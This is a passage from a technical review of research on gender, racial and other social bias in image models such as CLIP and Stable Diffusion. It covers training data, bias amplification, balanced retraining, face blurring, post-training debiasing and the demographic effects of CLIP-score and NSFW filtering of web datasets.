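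Deleting bad labels can't be enough, because the two models showed these associations without using any labels. The associations most likely came from which people, objects and settings appear together in the pictures. Steed and Caliskan didn't measure this in ImageNet, but they point to OpenImages, another collection of web photographs, in which women appear more often in homes and hotels and men more often on industrial and construction sites. Some of the similarity may also come from the test pictures, for example if men and offices are both photographed with dark suits. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing pictures of people against plain backgrounds.

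### How well the data predict gender bias

Unlike Steed and Caliskan, Girrbach and colleagues could compare a model's associations with counts from its own training data, because their classifiers had labelled the people in nearly all of LAION-400M, which had been used to train several CLIP-type models.

The study used two lists of words that describe people. One has 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The other, called So-B-IT, has 405 words, including many adjectives. The study kept only words that were in WordNet and appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions, which left 2,261 from the first list and 356 from the second.

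For each word $c$, they found every caption containing it and kept the images that showed only women or only men. The bias in the data is the share of these images that show women:

$$\text{Data bias}(c) = \frac{\text{images of only women}}{\text{images of only women} + \text{images of only men}}$$

If 900 such images are paired with "nurse" and 810 of them show women, the data bias is 0.9. The measure is simple enough to apply to thousands of words, but it ignores their context, so a girl in a "sailor dress" counts towards "sailor".

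To measure the bias in CLIP, they took a set of pictures of women, $F$, and a set of pictures of men, $M$. They calculated how similar the model considered the word to each picture, subtracted the average for men from the average for women, and divided by the standard deviation across all the pictures, $\sigma$:

$$d(c) = \frac{\overline{\cos}(c, F) - \overline{\cos}(c, M)}{\sigma}$$

A positive value means the model associates the word more with women. If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.20 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the value is 0.8.

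The researchers also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They prompted it with "A picture of a" followed by each word, and kept only images showing exactly one person whose gender another model could label. They collected 100 images per word and version, or 742,000 in total, and measured bias by the share of women.

| Model | Pictures used for the test | Correlation with data bias | R² |
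|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | Two other sets | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 | Generated by the model | 0.80 | 0.64 and 0.63 |

When the prediction is a straight line, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.80 gives an R² of 0.64. Predicting the model's bias for each word from the best straight line through the data bias therefore leaves 36% of the total squared error that would come from always guessing the average. The typical error falls by only 40%, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The share of women in the training images thus predicts the general pattern well, but the prediction for a particular word can be quite wrong.

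These are strong correlations for such a crude count, and they held across 12 CLIP-type models. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since a share estimated from 100 generated images can easily be off by five percentage points. Some also arises because a word can acquire an association indirectly, through other words that often appear in the same captions. The relationship also isn't quite linear. CLIP associates words that are evenly split in the data somewhat more with men, and Stable Diffusion tends to push moderate imbalances towards the extremes. But allowing for a curve raised R² by only one to three points.

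The correlation doesn't prove that LAION's images caused the bias. A model trained on a different collection of web pages might show much the same pattern, because the same stereotypes appear across the web. For example, both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted their behaviour about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Testing whether the images caused the bias requires changing the data and retraining the model.

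The link was also weaker for the So-B-IT words, probably because many of them often describe things other than people. In a separate analysis of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned male in both the data and CLIP. But the data did not predict well which crime words leaned male most strongly. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. Another reason may be that the words varied so little in how strongly they leaned male, which left less variation to predict.

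The results for race were inconclusive because each word had too few images of non-White people. This is a serious gap, since the largest imbalance in the captions is how often crime words appear with people who look Middle Eastern. The study doesn't establish how much of that imbalance the models reproduce.

### Bias amplification

R² measures how closely model bias follows data bias, so it would be the same if a model doubled every imbalance in its training data or halved every one. It therefore doesn't show whether models make imbalances larger, which *Men Also Like Shopping* (Jieyu Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to measure in image recognition.

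"Men Also Like Shopping" (Zhao et al., 2017) measured how much a model amplified the gender imbalance in its training data. It used imSitu, a dataset that labels each photograph with the activity and who is doing it. In the training images of cooking, 66% of the cooks were women. A model trained on them labelled 84% of the cooks in new images as women, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

Across the 212 activities, the model's predictions amplified the gender imbalance in the training images by an average of 5 percentage points. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which at least 70% of the people were of one gender, and 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object in COCO. Some activities changed much more, such as serving, where women made up 60% of the people in the training images and 88% in the model's predictions.

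A model can amplify bias simply because it is trained to be accurate. If 66% of the cooks in a dataset are women, a model that can't identify a cook's gender from the picture will be right most often if it always predicts "woman". Suppose it identifies gender correctly in half the pictures and predicts "woman" in the rest. It will label 66% of the cooks in the first half as women and 100% in the second, or 83% overall. This is close to the 84% found in the 2017 study, though the study doesn't show that its model worked this way. A model that is better at recognising gender has to guess less often, so the 2017 results are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

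The researchers also reduced amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO without retraining the model, and accuracy hardly changed. They adjusted the model's predictions so that the ratio of men to women for each activity or object stayed close to the ratio in the training data. Some of the amplification therefore came from how the model turned its scores into answers.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021) later criticised the measure in *Directional Bias Amplification* because it combines different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is overall. A model might assume that a cook is a woman, or that a woman in a kitchen is cooking, and these errors may need different fixes.

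An object's gender skew has to be read against the overall share of men in the dataset. By the 2017 measure, 86.6% of COCO's objects lean towards men, with men in an average of 65% of the relevant images. But men make up 69.2% of the images with a gender label in Meister and colleagues' version of COCO, so an object that appears with men 65% of the time is slightly less skewed towards men than the dataset as a whole.

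Newer measures have problems too. According to *DPA* (2024), no earlier measure could both separate the two directions and distinguish increases from decreases when the training data are balanced. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports that scores from a widely known measure for captions can change with the software used to turn sentences into numbers.

For image generators, the dispute is mainly about which training images to use for comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with the LAION images whose captions named the same occupation. They studied 62 occupations, with four prompts for each and 500 generated images per prompt. Their measure is the change in distance from an even split, where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$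 the percentage in the training images:

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated images, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But many training captions mentioned gender, as in "female engineer", while the prompts did not. Among the training images of engineers whose captions left gender out, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images, so by that comparison the model did not amplify the bias.

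People often mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training images, but only 30% of the male ones. The word "president" in captions also often referred to the head of a company or organisation, whereas the model produced pictures of national leaders when prompted with it. The researchers made the captions and prompts progressively more alike and recalculated amplification each time.

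| What the researchers compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Prompts with random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions with images generated from the same captions | 0.68 |

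The last row understates the model's amplification because many of those captions specified the person's gender, and the model almost always followed them. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that left gender out, so most of the original 12.57 points still came from comparing dissimilar texts.

The remaining amplification may be larger than these figures suggest, because Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations that were mostly female in the training images but mostly male in the generated ones, or the reverse. Girrbach and colleagues later found that many words associated with women in the data produced mainly pictures of men, the kind of reversal that Seshadri and colleagues excluded. Amplification also varied with the prompt. In the closest comparison between prompts and captions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Part of the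 bias may also come from the component that processes the prompt, which OpenAI trained on data it never published.

Adding many pictures captioned "female engineer" to a dataset would balance the numbers of male and female engineers, but it might do little to change the results for a user who types only "engineer", because the pictures most relevant to that prompt would still mostly show men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like the prompts people use.

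The same model can amplify bias by different amounts depending on how it generates images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the generation settings and found that this could either increase or reduce bias. One setting controls how strictly the image follows the prompt. The researchers expected higher values to push images towards the most typical version of what the prompt describes, which is often the stereotyped one.

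Roos and colleagues also warn against using "amplification" for comparisons with the real world, since a model can differ from reality by copying its data exactly. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) uses the word this way when it compares images from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US employment statistics. On average, the share of women in the images was below the employment figures by 27.1 percentage points for version 1.5, 31.2 for SDXL and 20.4 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of US scientists in those statistics, but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the generated images. Users see this gap, but measuring how much of it the models added would require counts from the training images.

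## What happens when models are retrained on balanced or altered data

Retraining is a stronger test of whether data cause bias than the correlation between LAION-400M and CLIP. Researchers train one model on the original data and another on an altered version, keeping everything else the same. If the second model is consistently less biased, the change in the data must be the reason.

Few researchers can retrain large models on altered data, because each altered dataset requires a complete new training run. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, call retraining "computationally impractical" for models like CLIP. Most experiments therefore use small datasets such as COCO, or fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on new data. A fine-tuned model may keep some of what it learned before, so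 fine-tuning is a weaker test of where a bias came from.

### Balanced labels in COCO and imSitu

Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). They fine-tuned a standard image classifier to identify objects in COCO images or activities in imSitu images, but not people's gender. They then removed images until each object or activity appeared with about as many men as women, and retrained the classifier.

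To measure bias, they had a second classifier guess the gender of the person in each picture from the first model's output alone. If the model reports a tie and a skateboard, for example, the person is probably a man. The researchers call the share of correct guesses leakage, and random guessing gives 50%. The correct labels also leak gender, since men and women appear with different objects. Amplification is the extra leakage that the model adds:

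$$\Delta = \lambda_M - \lambda_D$$

Here $\lambda_M$ is the leakage from the model's output, and $\lambda_D$ is the leakage from the correct labels after the researchers added random errors to make the labels only as accurate as the model.

| Training data | Men / women | Leakage from the model | Leakage from equally accurate labels | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 |
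| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 63.22% | 52.85% | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 76.93% | 56.46% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 74.83% | 53.20% | 21.63 |

Balancing the training data by gender left the models' amplification of gender bias about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on things in the images that nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and, across the dataset, appear more often with women than with men. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking will then label more women than men as cooks.

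The paper's results are slightly more favorable to balancing than its title suggests. Balancing COCO reduced leakage from the model by about seven points, roughly a third of the way to chance. Amplification stayed the same only because leakage from the labels fell by a similar amount. But some of the improvement may just reflect a worse model, since the balanced version had only 27% as many pictures and accuracy fell substantially.

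The comparison also makes amplification easier to find, because the second classifier saw the model's numerical scores but only a yes or no for each correct label. Scores carry more information, so they could reveal more about gender even if the model's final answers did not. The experiment shows that a model trained on balanced labels can still learn information about gender, but it is weaker evidence about how often gender changes the labels the model predicts.

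### Balancing a billion image-text pairs

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran the largest retraining experiment, for which they developed their definitions of representation bias and association bias. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a web-scraped dataset. They trained some models on the original data and others on a version with balanced numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. A third version also removed correlations between gender and proxies that a language model had suggested, such as "computer" and "briefcase".

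To balance the data, an algorithm gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the dataset. With $s_k$ marking whether a pair shows group $k$, $\pi_k$ the group's target share and $y_r$ marking whether label $r$ applies, the weights should satisfy two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)] \approx 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r] \approx 0$$

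The first condition gives each group its target share of the whole dataset, and the second gives it the same share of the pairs with each label. In the invented set of 80 men (40 of them doctors) and 20 women (2 of them doctors), the algorithm could meet both conditions by keeping all the women, 2 of the male doctors and 18 of the other men, which would leave 40 of the 100 images. Balancing WebLI removed only about 10% of the pairs, presumably because many of them show no people or mention no occupation.

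The researchers included proxies because balancing occupations alone can leave indirect links between occupation and gender. In their example, CLIP might associate pilots with men even if half the pilots in the data are women, because a cockpit looks like a machine and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of pilots in cockpits, half of them women, and 1,000 pictures of people with cars and engines, 900 of them men, whose captions name no occupation. The word "pilot" appears equally often with men and women. But 1,400 of the 2,000 people shown with machinery are men, so a model that has learned to connect machinery with men may connect pilots with men too. Balancing the proxy "machine", for example by dropping 800 of the pictures of men with cars and engines, would remove the link between machinery and men.

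The researchers tested representation bias by comparing the probabilities that CLIP assigned to "man" and "woman" for about 8,000 ImageNet-1K pictures, most of which give no reason to prefer either gender. Models trained on the original data leaned towards one gender, and training on more examples barely helped. Balancing the data reduced the bias, and including proxies usually reduced it further.

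To test association bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured how strongly CLIP matched occupations to pictures of men and women from three datasets. Longer training on the original data made the bias worse, probably because the model had more time to learn the stereotypes. Balancing gender and occupation reduced it, but adding proxies made the result worse than balancing without them. The researchers think the extra conditions competed with the original ones. When the algorithm can't meet every condition, it reaches a compromise that may leave more of the correlation between gender and occupation in place.

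Some models were trained on original data and then balanced data, or the reverse, with the switch after 10% or 90% of training. Representation bias depended mostly on which data came last. Using balanced data for only the final 10% of training largely removed it, while going back to the original data for the final 10% largely restored it. Association bias depended on the share of training done on balanced data, regardless of order, so changing the data for the final 10% made little difference.

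This may be because a general preference for "man" over "woman" is a single tendency that training can shift quickly, while associations with dozens of occupations take many examples to change. Whatever the reason, a developer who wants to reduce occupational stereotypes should balance the data from the start. Fixing the model's default gender at the end is easier, but later fine-tuning on unbalanced data could undo it.

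Balancing did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy at telling men from women. It improved their average accuracy at classifying images but made them worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. The researchers traced both effects to the fact that balancing mostly removed picture-caption pairs that involve people, which left a larger share of other pictures to learn from. Most classification tests contain few people, while more than 40% of the pictures in retrieval tests like COCO include them.

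The loss in retrieval is avoidable. In a second experiment, the researchers first removed poorly matched image-text pairs, then trained SigLIP, a newer CLIP-type model, on 10 billion examples. They measured association bias by showing the model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asking which person had a given occupation. The score is the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

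| Test of SigLIP | Original data | Balanced, with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP (people in everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet-1K | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Right picture among the top five, COCO | 73.4% | 73.7% |

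A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split was about 65% to 35%. The bias fell by 12% to 28%, depending on the test set, so most of it remained. Balancing without proxies might have reduced it more, since proxies had made association bias worse in the CLIP models.

These experiments are the best evidence that the data cause part of CLIP's gender bias, because changing the data changed the bias. The remaining bias could come from indirect links that the proxies missed, or from mistakes by the software that labelled gender and occupation. The study didn't balance race, which would be harder because race labels are less reliable and some groups appear in far fewer pictures.

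*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared SigLIP models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion examples. Training on the larger dataset narrowed differences in accuracy between groups but did not reduce representation bias or association bias.

### Why a dataset is so hard to balance

Balancing works only on features that someone has labelled, but gender cues appear throughout photographs, even in their average colours. Meister and colleagues could also predict gender from which of COCO's 80 labelled object categories were present, with an AUC of 75.4%. Using just ten categories picked at random still gave an AUC of 58.0%. People labelled female took up 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

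Including equal numbers of men and women would not remove these cues. Meister and colleagues repeated their tests, which hid either the person or the background, on gender-balanced data and got similar results. To remove the cues, a dataset maker would also have to balance objects, colours, poses and distances from the camera. The researchers therefore advise developers to decide which differences are harmful for a particular use and to check a model's results separately for each group.

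Combinations of features can also reveal gender, even when each feature is balanced on its own. Suppose a dataset has 50 pictures of men and 50 of women. Of the men, 25 appear with both a dog and a couch, and 25 with neither. Of the women, 25 appear with only a dog, and 25 with only a couch. Each object is perfectly balanced because it appears with 25 men and 25 women. But every picture with both objects or neither shows a man, so a model can still use the objects to predict gender.

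Choosing among existing pictures can't balance every combination of objects across genders, because 51 objects can form more than two quadrillion combinations. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) had only 28,487 training pictures from COCO. To avoid this problem, they used an image generator to paint over the people in each picture, producing one version with a man and another with a woman. The rest of the scene stayed the same, so in principle every combination of objects appeared equally often with each gender.

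Researchers generated 30 candidates per gender for each picture and used software to choose the one that best matched the prompt and the original picture's objects and colours. They then fine-tuned several models on the chosen pictures and compared them with models trained on resampled data. Resampling either repeats pictures of under-represented combinations of gender and object (oversampling) or discards pictures of over-represented ones (undersampling).

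The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. For the second column, the researchers hid the people in the test pictures and compared how often the model predicted each gender. A value of 1 would mean it predicted each equally often. The third column measures amplification much as Wang and colleagues did, where 0 is ideal.

| Training data | Accuracy (mean average precision) | Ratio of predicted genders | Amplification |
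|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Oversampled | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Undersampled | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original plus generated people | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Generated people only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Oversampling and undersampling both reduced bias but made the model less accurate. For ClipCap, a captioning model, resampling even increased a measure of stereotyped language, from 2.2 to 3.5 with oversampling and 4.1 with undersampling. The dataset with only generated people gave the most even gender predictions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

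Mixing real and generated people worked less well because it created a new clue to gender. COCO has more men than women, so most of the people added to balance it were generated women, and a model could learn to associate traces of image generation with women. To check this, Hirota and colleagues regenerated a random body part of people in the test pictures without changing anyone's gender. The ratio of predicted men to women fell from 3.7 to 1.5 for the classifier trained on the mixed data, but only from 1.9 to 1.8 for the one trained entirely on generated people.

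The generated scenes also matched the originals less closely than the method assumes. Human reviewers judged the objects near the person to be similar in only 57% of cases, even after the software had chosen the best candidates. If the generator tends to place different objects near women than near men, it could add new stereotypes. The low bias scores suggest this wasn't a large problem for the features the researchers tested, but other features could still be affected.

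### Removing faces or people

Another approach is to remove people's faces, or people altogether. The main reason has been privacy, since most people in web photographs never agreed to appear in a dataset. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, used a face detector and crowdworkers to find 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of ImageNet-1K. They blurred the faces and trained 15 kinds of classifier on the altered dataset.

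Training on images with blurred faces lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The losses were largest for objects that people hold or wear close to their faces, such as harmonicas and masks, where the share of images with a correct label among the model's top five guesses fell by almost nine points. When fine-tuned for new tasks, models trained on blurred images did about as well as those trained on unblurred ones.

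Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a dataset of about 1.4 million photographs without people. They started with 100 million Flickr images, kept those with a permissive licence and used software to remove any with people. They then kept at most 80 images per photographer and had paid workers check what was left. PASS has no labels, so models learn from the images alone, as iGPT and SimCLRv2 did.

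Models trained on PASS performed nearly as well as those trained on ImageNet-1K, even on tasks involving people. After fine-tuning on COCO for object detection, they reached an average precision of 38.0, compared with 38.7 for the ImageNet-1K models. For estimating body poses, the PASS models scored 64.9 and the ImageNet-1K models 65.0.

The main experiments on blurred ImageNet and PASS measured accuracy, not bias, so they don't show whether removing faces or people makes a model fairer. Asano and colleagues warn that PASS is "by no means bias-free", partly because its photographs come mostly from Western countries and Japan. Because PASS contains no people, a model can't learn from it which objects appear with men and which with women. But the model could pick up stereotypes later, since developers still need pictures of people to fine-tune it for tasks that involve them.

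Earlier experiments had mixed results on how much a model's initial training affects its bias after fine-tuning. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites one study that found no effect and another that found an effect only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased.

Two studies tested whether hiding faces reduces bias, and both found little effect. When Wang and colleagues blacked out the faces in COCO, bias amplification fell only from 9.93 to 9.29. Blacking out the whole person reduced it to 5.96 but also made the model less accurate, partly because this can hide objects people are holding.

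*Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (He, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) blurred the faces in COCO or replaced them with generated ones, including a version balanced by gender and race. Models trained on these images detected objects as well as before. But a simple classifier could still tell men from women from the models' internal representations, with about 80% accuracy on one test set whether the faces were original, blurred or balanced. Hair, bodies and clothes probably still indicated gender.

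He and colleagues also ran Steed and Caliskan's association test and found only small, inconsistent changes. A network with random weights, which had not learned from any pictures, showed highly significant associations too. The test may therefore partly measure visual similarities between the test pictures, which is a reason to give Steed and Caliskan's results less weight.

Blurring faces in training images doesn't stop a model from learning about faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) examined parts of models trained on blurred ImageNet images and found that fewer responded specifically to unblurred faces, but some still did. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) found that replacing faces with realistic generated ones to protect privacy reduced accuracy only slightly, while hiding whole bodies with traditional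 methods such as blurring reduced it much more.

### Correcting the model instead of the data

Many methods change how the model learns or how it behaves after training, rather than changing the data. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the model's internal representations while the model learns to do its task and make those predictions fail. On COCO, this cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 with only a small loss of accuracy, a much better result than balancing had produced. Combining it with balanced data reduced amplification to 2.51, but the small dataset again made the model much less accurate.

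Whether a correction appears to reduce bias can depend on the measure. The correction from "Men Also Like Shopping" nearly halved bias amplification on its original measure, but when Wang and colleagues tested it using leakage, amplification on COCO rose slightly, from 12.85 to 13.15.

Recent methods mostly correct CLIP after training. Lian and colleagues start with a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" and have a language model write male and female versions of it. CLIP turns each version into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists gives a direction that represents gender for that prompt. The method reduces the part of the original prompt's list that lies along this direction. Removing all of it would make the prompt equally similar to "male doctor" and "female doctor" but might change the prompt's meaning, so a formula sets how much to remove. The method needs no new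 training data or labels.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, instead look for the parts of the model's representation that respond to particular groups. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's output into many features, most of which are inactive for any one input. For each group, they switch off the strongest feature that is active for at least 90% of that group's examples but doesn't meet that threshold for any other group.

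The researchers tested their method, DebiasLens, by having CLIP find the 1,000 FairFace pictures closest to prompts that don't mention gender. The table shows the gender imbalance in the results, where 0 means equal numbers of men and women.

| Method | Prompts with adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without correction | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 |
| Projection, an earlier method that removes a gender direction | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 |
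| SANER, which trains a small added layer | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| DebiasLens, applied to text | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| DebiasLens, applied to images | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |

On the usual definition of this score, 33.5 means about 70% of the pictures show the same gender, and 16.2 means about 59%. DebiasLens roughly halved the imbalance for occupations when applied to text, but didn't help with activities when applied to images. The older projection method made the occupation results worse.

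These reductions look larger than the 12% to 28% that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues got from balancing SigLIP's training data, but the two studies used different models and tests. Such methods work at different stages of training and often come with measures specific to one dataset, so *VB-Mitigator* (2025) was built as a software framework for comparing them. An even mix of search results also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found that CLIP recognised male and female legal secretaries equally well but was much better at recognising male lawyers than female ones, so a method that balances the results for "lawyer" might still miss many female lawyers.

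Correcting bias can also damage a model's other abilities. An and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for larger vision-language models in which removing parameters linked to bias made the models much worse at general tasks. The best compromise was to fine-tune the models by training a small number of added parameters, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

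## What automatic filtering does to the people in a dataset

Balancing removes pictures to change who appears in a dataset. Filters for bad captions and pornography can also change who appears, usually unintentionally.

### How a filter passes on its bias

Web-scraped datasets usually go through two filters. One drops image-text pairs with low CLIP similarity scores, which makes models more accurate. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found that their best filter, which included CLIP scores, raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K by 6.9 percentage points over training on the whole pool for just as long. Researchers still use CLIP filtering as a baseline. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compared filters that an AI agent designed for a DataComp pool with keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

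A safety filter uses a classifier to estimate how likely an image or caption is to be sexual, violent or hateful, and the dataset's makers drop anything that scores above a cut-off. Gadre and colleagues removed about 19% of 16.8 billion image-caption pairs this way before releasing their pool, so even their "unfiltered" pool had already been filtered for safety.

Both filters rely on models trained on data, so they can be biased too. Suppose CLIP has learned to associate mechanics with men. It might give the caption "mechanic at work" a similarity of 0.25 with a picture of a man and 0.24 with an equally good picture of a woman. If the cut-off is 0.243, only the man's picture stays in the dataset. Women then make up a smaller share of the mechanics in the dataset than on the web, and the imbalance can grow again if a model trained on that dataset is used as the next filter.

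How much a filter changes the balance between men and women depends on the ratio of their pass rates, $p_m$ and $p_f$:

$$\frac{\text{men after}}{\text{women after}} = \frac{\text{men before}}{\text{women before}} \times \frac{p_m}{p_f}$$

If a dataset has two men for every woman, a filter that keeps 30% of the men and 20% of the women leaves three men for every woman.

### Who passes the CLIP filter

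Hong and colleagues measured pass rates in the small version of DataComp's pool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They kept the 3.84 million pairs (30%) with the highest CLIP scores and compared how many images or captions from each group remained.

To compare men and women, they ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, on 100,000 of the images. It found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, and the male pass rate was about 3.8 percentage points higher. These figures are enough to work out both pass rates:

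$$1.639 = 1.421 \times \frac{p_m}{p_f}, \qquad p_m - p_f = 0.038$$

Filtering kept an estimated 28.6% of the images of men and 24.8% of the images of women. Women's share of the images fell from 41.3% to 37.9%, a smaller change than the jump from 42.1% to 63.9% might suggest.

The researchers repeated the comparison without Rekognition's gender labels. They used CLIP to find the seven most similar portraits in the Chicago Face Database, and kept only faces for which all seven people had reported the same gender. Of the faces labelled female, 608 of 2,444 passed (24.9%), compared with 847 of 3,070 labelled male (27.6%). Chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 40. This is only a partial check, because it used the same sample of images.

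The gender gap also depends on age. Among people who looked younger than 20, female faces were more common than male faces and passed the filter more often. The reverse was true above that age, and older women had particularly low pass rates. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that are already scarce.

Faces labelled Black had the highest pass rate, followed by those labelled Latino, White and Asian. White people made up 66.8% of the faces before filtering, so the filter did not simply favour the largest racial group. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women.

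The race labels are less certain than the gender labels. The researchers assigned them by comparing each face with its five nearest neighbours in the Chicago Face Database. On held-out portraits, this method was right 90.6% of the time overall, but only 65% for Latina women. The comparison of pass rates also doesn't adjust for caption language, which might lower the rate for Asian faces. A high pass rate isn't necessarily good for a group, because CLIP may give high scores to pictures that fit a stereotype. A dataset could keep many pictures of Black men while showing them in only a few roles.

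To study groups that can't be identified from a face, Hong and colleagues searched the captions for identity words, excluding "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. An earlier audit had found the same pattern in a text dataset's word-based filter, but that filter targeted offensive language, which CLIP was not trained to detect.

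The pass rates are probably low partly because a photograph rarely shows someone's sexuality, so CLIP finds little in the image to match the word "bisexual." Some of the captions may also have been pornographic, and the filter kept few explicit captions. The study didn't test either explanation. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data has fewer examples of how people use these words.

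The researchers also looked for words whose pass rate depended on whether the caption mentioned a man or a woman. Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men. These differences fit familiar stereotypes, but chance probably produced some of the gaps, because the researchers reported the 20 words with the widest gaps in each direction, and some of those words appeared in only about 100 captions.

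Language made a much larger difference than gender. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. If 30% of all captions passed, English captions would make up about 57% of the filtered data (0.355 × 0.48 ÷ 0.30), and only about 20% of the other captions would pass. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so it can't reliably score a Thai caption, however accurate the caption is. Spanish, Dutch and French captions passed more often than those in most other non-English languages.

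Websites with domains or servers in non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. The gap shrank when the researchers looked only at English captions, so language explains part of it, but some non-Western sources still did worse. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rates. They sell pictures through search, so they have a good reason to write literal captions.

Differences between websites could also explain part of the gender gap. If pictures of men come more often from sites with careful captions, their pictures would pass more often even if the filter were unbiased. Hong and colleagues therefore say their results don't show that changing only the person's group would change the score. Testing that would require pairs of pictures with the same caption and scene but people from different groups. The pass rates do show how the filter changed the dataset, which is what affects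 a model trained on it.

### Safety filters and pictures of women

A safety filter can reduce the number of women in a dataset in two ways. It may correctly remove sexual images, which more often show women, or it may wrongly remove innocent pictures of women. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured the second effect in three classifiers:

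- NSFW-CNN is a conventional image classifier that had been used to filter a dataset called RedCaps.
- CLIP-classifier is a small network that takes CLIP's output as its input. LAION released it with LAION-5B so that users could filter the data themselves.
- CLIP-distance compares an image with 17 undisclosed concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used it to block generated images.

They ran the classifiers on pictures from Conceptual Captions and COCO in which everyone had the same perceived gender. They treated all the pictures as safe, so every flag counted as an error. The table shows the share of pictures each classifier wrongly flagged.

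| Classifier | Women, Conceptual Captions | Men, Conceptual Captions | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier had the worst result, flagging nearly one in five pictures of women from Conceptual Captions. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing. A few of the flags may have been correct, since Leu and colleagues describe some of the pictures as having a more sexually explicit tone. But the gender gap also appears in COCO's everyday scenes, where the classifier flagged women about six times as often as men.

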